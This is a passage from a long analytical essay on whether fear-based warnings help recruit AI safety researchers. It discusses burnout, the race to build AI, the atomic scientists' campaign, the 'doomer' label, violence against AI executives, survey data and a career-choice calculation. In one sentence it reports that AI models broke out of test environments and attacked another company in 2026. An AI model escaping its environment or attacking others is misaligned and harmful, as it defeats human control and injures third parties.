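Recruiters also need to persuade far fewer people than a campaign for a law does. The campaign needs a message that works on the average voter, but a recruiter looking for a handful of unusual people could do well with one that most listeners dislike. Suppose a thousand researchers hear a stark warning, 900 find it ridiculous and ten change career. By the standards of public opinion research the warning has failed, yet it has recruited twice as many people as a talk that everyone enjoyed but only five acted on. Trippenbach and colleagues come close to this point in a footnote, where they write that early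 warnings of mortal danger moved everyone in the AI safety community to act, and suggest that its members are unusual in being able to face such messages and still work effectively. "Everyone" is too strong, since some safety researchers joined because they found the problem intellectually interesting. But if even half of them came because of a frightening argument, a poll of the general public would be a poor way to find out what will attract the next ones.

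## Despair, racing and hostility as effects of fear

A stark warning that recruits ten of every thousand people who hear it as researchers also affects some of the other 990. People who believe it may exhaust themselves with worry, decide to build the dangerous technology before somebody worse does, or become hostile to those they blame. The warning has then backfired through its side effects. The fifth premise of the case against fear, that it causes harms of its own, depends on effects like these.

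### Two decades of alarm

Most of those who complain that fear wears people out have lived with it themselves. Valentine co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which split off from MIRI to run workshops on clear thinking. He left in 2018 and, according to his forum profile, realised two years later that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug".

In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, written in mid-2025, Valentine argues that the community around LessWrong has spent about two decades trying to frighten people into action, usually giving money or helping to frighten others, and only sometimes joining alignment research. Valentine thinks fear is useful in a burning house, where everyone has to move at once. But if the house is sinking into quicksand over decades, nobody can stay alarmed for that long, and the occupants end up exhausted and in the same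 danger. Burnout is even more likely when their efforts seem to change nothing.

Valentine also blames fear for bad behaviour. He says he has seen people use good goals to excuse bad actions, deceive others about what projects were for, and dismiss outsiders as "NPCs", the background characters in video games. He admits that he hasn't always behaved well himself. If he is right, fear harms the work as well as the people doing it, because people who think this way will misjudge which projects help.

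In a more speculative part of the essay, Valentine traces the desperate tone of some discussions to pain from early childhood, which people express by making the danger sound ever worse. Valentine grants that AI is a real danger, that this process may not be happening at all, and that the theory would be hard to disprove. That difficulty is a serious weakness, because a believer can treat any reason for being afraid as a symptom.

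The evidence that fear causes burnout is mostly testimony like this. The panic that readers complained of under Ruthenis's essay, and the many essays on coping from 2022, show that some people in the field were distressed, but not how common distress was or whether warnings caused it. Anxious people may be drawn to the subject, and short contracts, long hours and failed projects exhaust researchers in every field. A convincing study would compare safety researchers with others in equally insecure jobs, and would start before the safety researchers had heard the warnings.

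One reader answered Valentine that the typical safety organisation makes a sober case that the risk is urgent and cheap to reduce, much as armed forces argue for defence spending, and does not tell anyone their family will die. The reader added that soldiers live with far more fear than safety researchers do, and thought the right response was to look after them, not to play down the threat.

Fear can be justified without being useful. A climber on a loose ledge has good reason to be afraid, but must stop shaking to get down. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky describes a steadier fear among the many people in 1945 who believed that if every country got nuclear weapons, somebody would eventually use them and their own families would burn. They treated this as an ordinary fact about the world and worked for an international system to prevent it.

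Valentine would prefer people to aim for a future they want, and recalls the hope that filled CFAR's early workshops. But hope may not work better than fear. In Sinclair and colleagues' climate trial, imagining a good future did not detectably raise people's intentions to act, though a single exercise is weak evidence about what sustains a person for decades. Valentine also says that CFAR's hopes faded because the organization never learned how to turn people into the heroes it wanted. Hopeful people evidently wear out too when results don't come, so lack of progress may cause much of the damage that Valentine attributes to fear.

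He proposed that if the situation in January 2028 felt much as it did in 2025, the community should seriously reconsider its focus on doom. The first commenter objected that most people who expect powerful AI soon think it is most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037, so a quiet 2028 would prove little. It is already hard to call the situation unchanged, since AI models broke out of test environments and attacked another company in the summer of 2026. Those events bear on whether the fear is justified, but even justified fear can exhaust people.

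### Building it first

Someone convinced that AI will be enormously powerful and dangerous may conclude that the safest course is to build it first. OpenAI is the usual example. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* states that *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the danger, partly motivated the company's founding, and documents from the time support this.

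In February 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, praised Bostrom's book on his blog and wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he emailed Elon Musk, who had publicly recommended the book the year before and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman wrote that he thought nobody could stop humanity from developing AI and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI launched that December, with an announcement that mentioned how much human-level AI could benefit society and how much it could damage it.

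Fear was therefore among the founders' stated motives, but not the only one. Altman's email also proposed that a non-profit should hold the technology for the world, and that the researchers should earn as much as people at a successful start-up. Much of the fear was about who would control AI, and people who fear that others will misuse it have an obvious reason to want control themselves. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and avoid an "AGI dictatorship". He worried that the control Musk wanted could make Musk the dictator.

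Valentine makes the more specific accusation that CFAR played a key part in inspiring Musk to create OpenAI. He offers no evidence for it, and in the emails it was Altman who proposed the project.

Fear of AI leads to racing only if a person also believes that nobody can stop the technology and that they would handle it better than their rivals. Altman's email expressed the first belief and implied the second. Yudkowsky is at least as frightened, but he thinks governments could halt development and that no company could control a superintelligence, so he wants a treaty. A recruiter who tells machine-learning researchers that superhuman AI is deadly and inevitable gives them the first belief, and professional pride may lead them to the second. Unlike most of the public, these researchers also have the skills to join the race. A calm speaker can also make the mistake of presenting AI as inevitable.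 In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, the researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

It is harder to say how much difference OpenAI's founding made. Google already owned DeepMind, which was trying to build AGI and would have continued without a rival. Yudkowsky himself argues that stopping one company or one researcher would not change where AI is heading, because others would buy the same chips and carry on. If so, adding one company may also have mattered less than critics suppose. But he was describing an industry with many competitors, and in 2015 very few organisations were openly trying to build AGI. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 did make its competitors hurry.

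Anthropic was another company of this kind, founded after OpenAI. Its founders promised to be more careful about safety than their rivals, and according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, its early investors included some of the safety movement's most influential donors. The donors' grants to non-profits also created a supply of trained people, some of whom went to work at AI companies. Ladish, who compared the fight against doom to a losing card game, was a security engineer at Anthropic until 2022. Daniel Filan, a safety researcher quoted in Transformer, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

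People who work at these companies can reply that leading AI developers, if they are careful, can study the most dangerous systems and show others how to handle them. Readers who accept this argument will not see the founding of Anthropic as a harmful side effect, while those who agree with Yudkowsky will see it as one of the worst.

### The atomic scientists' campaign

Scientists had set out to frighten the public once before. Many of those who built the atomic bomb had joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German one, so fear had already drawn them into one arms race. In the autumn of 1945, after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, some of them organised to prevent another. They argued that there was no defence against the bomb and that America could not keep it secret for long, so only international control could provide real safety. Harold Urey, a Nobel Prize-winning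 chemist, began his January 1946 magazine article "I'm a Frightened Man" by telling readers that he was writing to frighten them.

The campaigners could offer a concrete remedy. In June 1946 the American government proposed an international authority that would control the dangerous parts of atomic energy, with inspections and with punishments that no country could veto. America would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto, and by the end of the year the talks had stalled.

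In *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), the historian Paul Boyer argues that the fear outlasted the proposal it was meant to support. The scientists had convinced Americans that atomic war would be appalling, but could not control what Americans would conclude from that. As agreement became less likely and distrust of the Soviet Union grew, the same fear helped build support for American nuclear superiority and a crusade against communism. In 1950 Urey himself concluded, unhappily, that America should build the hydrogen bomb, because it would lose its liberty if it lost the arms race.

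The campaign was not mainly to blame for this. In August 1945, before the scientists had organised, Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb. The Soviet takeover of Eastern Europe, the discovery of Soviet spies and the first Soviet test in 1949 would have frightened Americans whatever Urey had written. The scientists also achieved one of their more immediate aims when a 1946 law gave control of America's atomic programme to civilians instead of the army.

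Yudkowsky thinks frightened people succeeded in the long run, since the United States and the Soviet Union eventually cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. But the main treaty for doing so dates from 1968, when each country already had thousands of these weapons, and people who expect superintelligence within a few years cannot wait that long for cooperation.

The campaign is an awkward case for Witte's model. It combined a severe threat with a clear remedy, as the model recommends, but the remedy depended on a rival government. When that government refused, people who were still afraid looked for a remedy their own country could carry out, and building more bombs was an obvious one.

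The comparison with AI is limited. The scientists were asking for a policy rather than recruiting colleagues, and nobody doubted that the bomb worked. They also warned about a weapon that was dangerous mainly in another country's hands, so an American could reasonably feel safer if America had more of them. A superintelligence that escapes human control would be as dangerous to the country that built it as to any other, so people who fear that outcome have less reason to want their own country to build it first. But in Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, more Americans were worried about people using AI to harm humanity than about AI agents doing harm on their own. Those who fear misuse are closer to the Americans Boyer described, and a warning about AI could make them want their own country to build it before China does.

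### The "doomer" label

People who raise the alarm about AI can also make enemies. Opponents of AI regulation call them "doomers", meaning people who expect catastrophe. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that super PACs, American political groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, have used the word against the whole AI safety community. Their backers include Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump. The groups accuse safety advocates of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. One network of these groups, Leading the Future, had reported raising more than $75 million by the spring of 2026 and claimed to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology.

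The label "doomer" can hurt people who never tried to frighten anyone. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, has complained publicly about lumping all critics of AI together as doomers. A researcher who makes Holtman's modest case for more safety work may be ignored because of what Yudkowsky wrote. Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit for fairness and accountability in AI, complains that the large sums going to opposing camps have led policymakers to treat AI safety as something to either embrace or resist, at the expense of civil rights.

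Still, companies usually oppose regulation that would cost them money without being provoked, as AI companies and their investors did when they lobbied against California's SB 1047. Frightening language gave the industry's campaigners a convenient name for their opponents, but the industry would probably have spent much of its lobbying money anyway.

### The attack on Altman's home

Prosecutors allege that on 10 April 2026 Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to a gate. Less than an hour later he went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he allegedly hit the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn down the building and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, and also faces federal charges.

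*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) describes a document that police found on him, entitled "Your Last Warning", which points to his apparent motive. According to the complaint, he used it to call for the killing of AI executives and investors, list names and addresses, and admit trying to kill Altman. He also warned of humanity's "impending extinction", according to court filings quoted in AP's *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home* (2026). He had taken part in online discussions of AI risk, and Fortune reported that in December 2025 he wrote on the public chat server of PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

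His lawyer, Diamond Ward, however, told AP that he acted because of a mental health crisis, not a desire to hurt anyone, and that he had publicly supported peaceful measures against the dangers of AI (*Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty*, 2026). In July she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). His parents said he had recently become ill and that they had been trying to get him treatment. An FBI official called the attack planned and targeted. Both accounts could be partly true, since a psychotic person may plan carefully and may build delusions out of what they have been reading.

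The documents, if genuine, show what he feared but not what made him violent. NonZero Newsletter reported that Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, read some of his posts and concluded that rhetoric about existential risk had radicalised him over a long period. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, replied that nobody knows how much such rhetoric changed him and how much he sought it out because of what he already felt. Altman suggested that a critical profile of Altman in The New Yorker that week was another influence. Altman also wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026).

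Hostility to the industry also has sources other than fear of extinction. Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that three days before the attack on Altman, somebody fired shots into an Indianapolis councilman's home and left a note reading "no data centers". Many of those who cheered the attack on Altman were ordinary Instagram users with no visible connection to AI safety. Transformer compares them with the admirers of Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing a health insurance executive in 2024.

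### What warners should do about violence

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI. More pointedly, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that doomers' ideas "do have consequences", and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, drew attention to the title of Soares and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Abrams (2026) recommends less apocalyptic rhetoric to help mitigate anti-tech violence.

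Safety groups condemned the attack at once. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026) called it "utterly indefensible". Yudkowsky argues that such violence is useless as well as wrong, because a ban on superintelligence has to apply everywhere, and if somebody removed one executive or company, others would take over. In Witte's terms, he wants people to keep perceiving the threat but not to see violence as an effective response to it. The argument may persuade people who reason about consequences, but probably not someone in a psychotic crisis.

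Mowshowitz would keep the warnings but change some of the wording. He thinks people who believe that building superintelligence would kill everyone should say so, because that is a claim about cause and effect. But he thinks they should stop calling developers murderers or evil, and stop saying that AI companies brought violence on themselves, even if they believe it. Recruiters would lose almost nothing by following this advice, since they don't need to call machine-learning researchers murderers to interest them in safety. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had already enforced a similar standard. It parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after little more than two weeks, when clips emerged in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories.

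Transformer puts some of the blame on the movement for sounding the alarm before it had built a broad coalition that could turn people's anxiety and anger into political action. A month before the attack, a San Francisco protest against the AI race drew at most a couple of hundred people. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) defends the group with a related argument, that frightened people look for ways to act and that without peaceful movements they would act alone, with nobody to restrain them. Mowshowitz thought this way of talking risked making matters worse.

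Climate campaigning gives the argument some support. Transformer points out that decades of warnings, some about human survival, have not led to the violence against oil executives that one would expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. This may be partly because climate campaigners have large organisations. But Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist who studies social movements, told Duffy that it is not unusual for a movement to produce a radical fringe, so having an organisation does not guarantee that a movement will avoid one. He added that radical outbursts have sometimes made a movement's moderates more credible.

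Moreno-Gama's history doesn't fit the argument well. He had been on PauseAI's server for about two years and posted 34 messages, and moderators warned him about one of them. PauseAI says he never joined a campaign or attended an event. Stop AI, a separate protest group, says he asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after he was told it would. He had peaceful ways to act and apparently did not want them. Other frightened people may have joined a protest instead of doing something worse, but nobody can count them because they leave no police record.

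## Why agreeing that safety matters does not commit a person to work on it

Most AI researchers think safety research deserves more effort, but very few of them do it. In the latest AI Impacts survey, from December 2024, 72% wanted society to give safety research more or much more priority, as Portfolio reported. The lowest count of people working full-time on existential risk from AI is about 1,100 worldwide.

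### What the 72% agreed to

AI Impacts has asked this question in four surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that in the first three, 49% of respondents wanted more priority for safety research in 2016, 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Nearly all the growth came before ChatGPT. Between 2022 and 2023, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster doubled, but support for safety research rose by only two points.

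The question was how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now. Someone who answers "more" has not said how much more, who should do it or what should lose funding to pay for it. The definition of safety research was also broad, covering any AI research aimed mainly at reducing risks instead of improving capabilities, so work on detecting faked videos would count. In the newest survey, 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, but only 46% thought the same of powerful AI with the wrong goals. At least a quarter of researchers therefore wanted more safety research without being very worried about the danger Holtman works on.

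People can also support safety research while dismissing others' fears about AI. In 2023, 55% of respondents thought that concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Supporters of safety research don't necessarily want to slow AI progress either. When AI Impacts asked researchers in December 2024 which pace of progress would make them most optimistic, 63% chose the current speed or a faster one. At least a third must have wanted both more safety research and no slowdown.

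Some researchers distrust these surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he had declined to take part because many questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face suspected that junior people were more likely to reply. That could inflate the result. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that, in the 2022 data, researchers with five years' experience or less were more sympathetic to alignment research.

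Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, answers the critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation does not mention risk, and about 95% of people who answered one question in 2023 finished the survey. Only 10.3% were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. If all of them wanted more safety research, excluding their answers would still leave about two thirds of the remaining respondents wanting it. But the views of the 85% of invitees who did not reply in 2023 are unknown.

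### How many people do the work

*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, written after the attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, estimates that between 1,100 and a few thousand people work on existential risks from AI. The Nature Conservancy, a single conservation charity, employs 3,000 to 4,000.

The lower figure matches the total in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which lists every relevant organisation found in searches and estimates the staff of each. It estimates the equivalent of 600 full-time workers in technical safety and 500 in other work, such as governance and advocacy. This method misses people who split their time, such as a language-model researcher who works on both alignment and improving benchmark scores. Commenters thought it also missed dozens of organisations. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* traces the higher figure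 to the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, which estimated several thousand people by including researchers at the large AI companies and universities.

In 2022 the same author had estimated 300 technical workers and 100 others. The field nearly tripled in about three years, while agreement that safety should be a priority rose by about four points. A change of mind among established researchers can't explain much of that growth. Some recruits may have agreed all along and later found a way into the field, and others may have been students whom AI Impacts would not have surveyed.

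AI Impacts sent its latest survey to 19,874 people who had published at leading venues. If respondents were typical, about 14,300 of the people surveyed want more safety research, or 24 for every technical safety worker in the 2025 count. These researchers are a small part of the potential workforce. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found about 1.6 million American job postings for AI development since 2010.

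### Two different judgements

A person who thinks the field should do more work on safety is judging how a society or a profession should divide its effort. To conclude that they should do the work themselves, they would also have to believe that they would be good at it, that they can make the sacrifices it requires, that they have a duty or a strong enough wish to do it, and that others won't do it well enough without them. They can reject any one of these and still think the field should do more.

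Suppose all 14,300 researchers want technical safety research to double in size. That takes 600 more people, or about 4% of them, so the other 96% can want the field to double without having to join it. If all of them joined, the field would grow to about 25 times its present size, far more than they wanted.

If all 14,300 stay where they are, the field doesn't double and they don't get what they wanted, even though each of them has been consistent. Critics can fairly complain about the group, but they would struggle to say which 600 people were at fault.

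Agreeing that AI safety should be a priority commits people more when they control more of the resources that could go to it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, and 70% of American voters agreed with it in a poll that July, according to Kestin and Soares. Those voters are not obliged to retrain as safety researchers because they agreed. A doctoral student who agrees controls only his or her own time, but the head of an AI company can move hundreds of people into safety work without changing jobs, so it is reasonable to ask what a signatory in that position did after signing.

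Researchers also distinguish between an important problem and one worth working on now. In a 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues described to AI researchers Stuart Russell's worry that an advanced AI will deliver exactly what people ask for rather than what they want. Of those asked, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. That view was easier to defend when such systems seemed decades away.

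### Being better at something else

Gates interviewed close to 100 researchers before the pilot study with Burns. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* summarises what they said about working on alignment. Some thought it important and planned to work on it, or had already tried. Others felt unqualified, or wanted to see more literature first.

Economists would add that even a qualified person may be more useful elsewhere. Suppose that in a year a vision specialist can produce ten useful results in computer vision or four in safety, while a statistician can produce three in either field. The specialist is better at safety research, but she gives up two and a half vision results for each safety result, while the statistician gives up only one. He has the comparative advantage in safety, so if only one of them moves, he should.

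This argument shows who should move first, but it doesn't show that the specialist should stay. If a safety result is worth more than two and a half vision results, both should move. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% could easily think a safety result is worth far more than that.

People also tend to judge their fit by the safety work they have heard of, which is mostly technical. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that the field most needs communicators, managers and people who can run organisations, and that experienced professionals could learn enough about AI safety from a week's reading and a weekend workshop. One commenter was "pretty skeptical", but allowed that this might be enough for some roles. A researcher who has managed a laboratory for ten years may be well qualified to run an alignment group even if they are not qualified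 to do the research themselves.

### Leaving it to others

A researcher can also think that the danger is serious but that dealing with it is somebody else's job. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. According to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the experts gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths, if nobody took further measures. They assigned the most responsibility for preventing this to the developers of general-purpose AI and to those who govern it, such as regulators. A university researcher who accepts all of this has no obvious reason to think the work falls to them.

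Relying on others to do a job is reasonable only if they are doing it. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about one half. SMARTmania reported that he thinks AI companies exaggerate how much their rivals' behaviour constrains them, since any of them could stop on its own. If academics leave safety to the companies and the companies wait for their rivals, both are relying on others who aren't acting.

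There is an economic reason to expect this. A world safe from AI is a public good, because nobody can keep others from enjoying it and one person's safety leaves no less for anyone else. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to provide such goods even when every member would benefit, because each does better by letting the others contribute. Governments usually solve the problem by taxing everyone and hiring a few people to do the work. A researcher who wants society to give safety more priority but stays in computer vision may be asking for this solution, which doesn't require every supporter to do the work themselves.

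On this view, agreement is useful because it helps to raise money. *2022 AI expert survey results* argues that safety research probably cannot get more public support unless AI researchers want it to.

But the public-good problem is an excuse only for people who would act for their own benefit. A researcher who is worried about everybody else cannot use it as a reason to stay in their current job, because other people would benefit from safety work just as much whether or not they contributed to it. The problem also can't fully explain researchers' choices, since purely self-interested researchers would move only for the salary or because the work interested them, and some people who joined the field say they came because they were worried about humanity.

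### How much morality can ask

In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that anyone who can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable importance ought to do so. In his example, a passer-by must wade into a pond to save a drowning child even if it ruins their clothes. If Singer is right, a researcher who could help prevent human extinction must do so even if it means giving up a career they love, because no career is as important as human survival.

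Bernard Williams objected to reasoning that treats a person's deepest commitments as one more quantity to weigh against the rest. In his 1973 example, George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he declines, the job will go to someone who would pursue the work more eagerly. Someone who has spent fifteen years on computer vision might feel the same way as George about being told to drop it. But the vision researcher has a weaker objection, because George would have to do something he thinks is wrong, while the researcher would only have to give up something enjoyable.

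Liam Murphy, another philosopher, proposed a limit based on fairness. Under it, people must do the share they would have if everyone did theirs, but they need not make up for those who do nothing. If 14,300 researchers wanted to double technical safety research and split the work equally, each would owe about 4% of their working time, or roughly two weeks a year, which is much less than a change of career. But the limit is hard to accept when others don't do their share. If two children are drowning and the only other adult walks away, few people would say that you may save one child and then go home.

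People can answer a survey about research priorities without settling the disagreement between these philosophers. A follower of Murphy and a follower of Singer can both tick "much more" and draw different conclusions about their own jobs.

### A worked example

A short calculation shows which motives could justify changing career to work on AI safety. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the most important one, the share of the risk that a single researcher can remove.

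Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, which is close to the median answer in the latest AI Impacts survey, and that one researcher removes a millionth of that risk over a career. The researcher then lowers the chance that everyone dies by 1 in 10 million. Suppose also that changing career costs $1 million in lost pay and other disadvantages, and that each life is valued at $10 million. American government agencies use about this value for a life when they decide whether safety rules are worth their cost. It means that a person would pay about $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death.

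The second column shows the results if the researcher becomes much more pessimistic, so that *p* rises to 90%, but also more hopeless, so that *s* falls to a tenth of what it was.

| | *p* = 10%, *s* = 1 in 1 million | *p* = 90%, *s* = 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the risk of extinction | 1 in 10 million | 0.9 in 10 million |
| Gain to a family of five | $5 | $4.50 |
| Lives saved on average, out of 8 billion | 800 | 720 |
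| Gain if every life counts fully | $8 billion | $7.2 billion |
| Weight on each stranger that justifies a $1 million cost | 1/8,000 | 1/7,200 |

A researcher who moves into AI safety to protect a family of five pays $1 million for a benefit worth $5. To break even, the researcher would have to remove a fifth of the entire risk. More fear hardly helps, because even if *p* were 100%, the family would gain only $50 unless *s* also rose. People who value their children at a hundred times the official figure would still fall far short of breaking even. Even well-founded fear for oneself and one's family therefore cannot justify the move.

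Concern for other people can justify changing career. If a stranger's life counts as much as one's own, the gain is 8,000 times the cost, so the change is worthwhile for anyone who gives each stranger at least 1/8,000 of the weight they give themselves. That means valuing each life saved at $1,250 or more.

Greater pessimism makes the case slightly weaker in this example, because *s* falls by a larger factor than the risk rises. Measuring progress in log odds, as Yudkowsky does, gives nearly the same result without assuming a tenfold fall in *s*. If one researcher raises the log odds of survival by a small fixed amount *ε*, the risk of extinction falls by about *p*(1 − *p*)*ε*. That is 0.09*ε* when *p* is either 10% or 90%. The reduction is largest at 50%, where it is 0.25*ε*, and is only about 0.01*ε* at 99%. Persuading someone that catastrophe is nearly certain therefore gives them little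 reason to join, unless they also have a reason to think that *ε* is large.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the chance of extinction is at least 10%, but he told Palisade's interviewers that he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. He stays because of *s*, which Witte calls response efficacy.

### What the example leaves out

The calculation is about what would justify a career change, but people often act without justification. A terrified father might change career for his children's sake without working out that they would gain a dollar each. Fear could therefore lead people to change career even though it gives them a bad reason to do so. Finding out how often this happens requires records of what people did.

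*s* could be wrong by a large factor. If 10,000 researchers together would remove half the risk, each would remove 1 part in 20,000 on average, which is 50 times the figure in the example. The family's gain would rise to only $250, so the self-regarding case would still fail. But *s* can also be close to zero, if someone almost as good would have taken the job. It can even be negative, if the work mainly helps make AI more capable. In that case, a researcher who cares about strangers has a strong reason not to change career.

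Disagreement about *p* matters more for sceptics than the table suggests. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which experienced forecasters gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. At 0.38%, with *s* unchanged, a researcher would have to give each stranger about 1/300 of full weight to justify the move. Convincing them that the chance is 10% would make the case for moving 26 times stronger. People who favour blunt warnings are right that the size of the risk matters here, provided that listeners don't lose hope as they become convinced.

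As a moral ideal, 1/8,000 is a tiny amount of concern, and few people would admit to caring less. But the charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that charities distributing mosquito nets can save a life for a few thousand dollars, and most people who could afford to give that much don't. Someone who wouldn't give $5,000 to save a stranger is acting as though a stranger counts for less than 1/2,000 of full weight, and may well be below 1/8,000 too. Such a person can believe everything safety researchers say about the danger and still not have sufficient reason, by their own values, to join them.

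Others will object to letting a chance of 1 in 10 million decide anything, and will compare it to Pascal's mugging. The comparison is not quite fair, because the danger in this example is not improbable. One person's chance of making the difference is small only because so many people share the work. Voters accept similar odds. In a close American state, the chance that one vote decides a presidential election has been estimated at about 1 in 10 million, and people still queue for an hour to vote, though they don't give up $1 million to do so.

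The example also counts only people alive now. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse because it prevents future generations from existing will reach a figure much larger than $8 billion, though philosophers disagree about whether a life that never begins is a loss.

A third option is for the vision researcher to keep her job and donate $40,000 a year for 25 years, which also comes to $1 million. If a safety researcher costs $200,000 a year, her donations pay for five years of someone else's work in place of 25 years of her own. Donating is the better choice only if the people she funds are at least five times as effective as she would be, which is possible if she is right that she has no talent for the subject.

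The $1 million loss varies from person to person. For someone who would lose only $100,000 by moving, a weight of 1/80,000 on each stranger is enough. A researcher who could earn as much in safety and would enjoy it as much needs hardly any altruism, and no fear, to move.

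## How often intentions turn into action

Someone can think AI safety deserves more effort without deciding to work on it, and can decide to work on it without ever starting. Psychologists have often measured the second gap, known as the intention–action gap, by comparing what people say they intend to do with what they later do. They mostly studied everyday behaviour such as exercise, diet and taking medication, so their figures can't simply be applied to careers. But the figures do show roughly how much a recruiter gains by changing researchers' intentions.

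### What a change of intention achieves

People carry out about half of their intentions, according to *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016). When Sheeran compared what people intended with what they did, most of the mismatch came from "inclined abstainers", who had intended to act but did not, rather than from people who acted when they had not intended to.

Across 422 studies, intentions had an average correlation of 0.53 with later behaviour, which accounts for 28% of the variation in what people do (McDermott, 2016). But a correlation doesn't show what happens when somebody changes a person's intention. For example, people who already run every week will say they intend to run next week, and their running contributes to the correlation even though no campaign caused it.

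Experiments give a better answer. In 2006 Webb and Sheeran pooled 47 in which a randomly assigned treatment had strengthened people's intentions. Intentions rose by *d* = 0.66 on average, but behaviour changed by only 0.36. Using the same conversion between *d* and odds ratios as for fear appeals, this means the treatments roughly tripled the odds of intending to act and doubled the odds of acting. If ten researchers in a thousand would have moved into AI safety anyway, a message this effective would raise the number to about 19, whereas someone who looked only at intentions would expect 32. Even 19 may be optimistic. McDermott contrasts the result with a later meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau, which covered only physical activity and found that less of the change in intentions carried over into behaviour.

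Agreeing with a concern is a step further from action than intending to act. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* cites a meta-analysis in which attitudes correlated with intentions at 0.64. If attitudes affect behaviour only through intentions, multiplying this by the correlation between intentions and behaviour gives 0.34 between attitudes and behaviour, or about 12% of the variation in behaviour. Those attitudes were about the action itself, such as whether the person thought getting vaccinated was a good idea. A researcher's opinion on how society should divide its research effort probably predicts their own behaviour even less well.

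### Why some intentions last

A doctoral student who sincerely intends to move into AI safety after her thesis may never get started, because the deadline for a fellowship passes while she is finishing a paper, or because she hasn't read enough to write a good application. If she does start, a supervisor's new project may draw her back. Sheeran and Webb describe both kinds of failure, and add that people are more likely to act on an intention when the action is easier. A career change takes a long series of preparatory steps, and she can intend to make the change without having planned how to begin.

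The best predictor of whether people will act on an intention is whether it stays the same over time. This is a problem for recruiters who rely on fear, because an intention formed out of fear may fade when the fear does. Goals framed as achieving something good also do better than goals framed as preventing something bad. In one study, people who worried about an upcoming psychotherapy appointment were more likely to miss it, regardless of how strongly they had intended to go. A researcher who finds extinction upsetting may likewise avoid a job that involves thinking about it every day.

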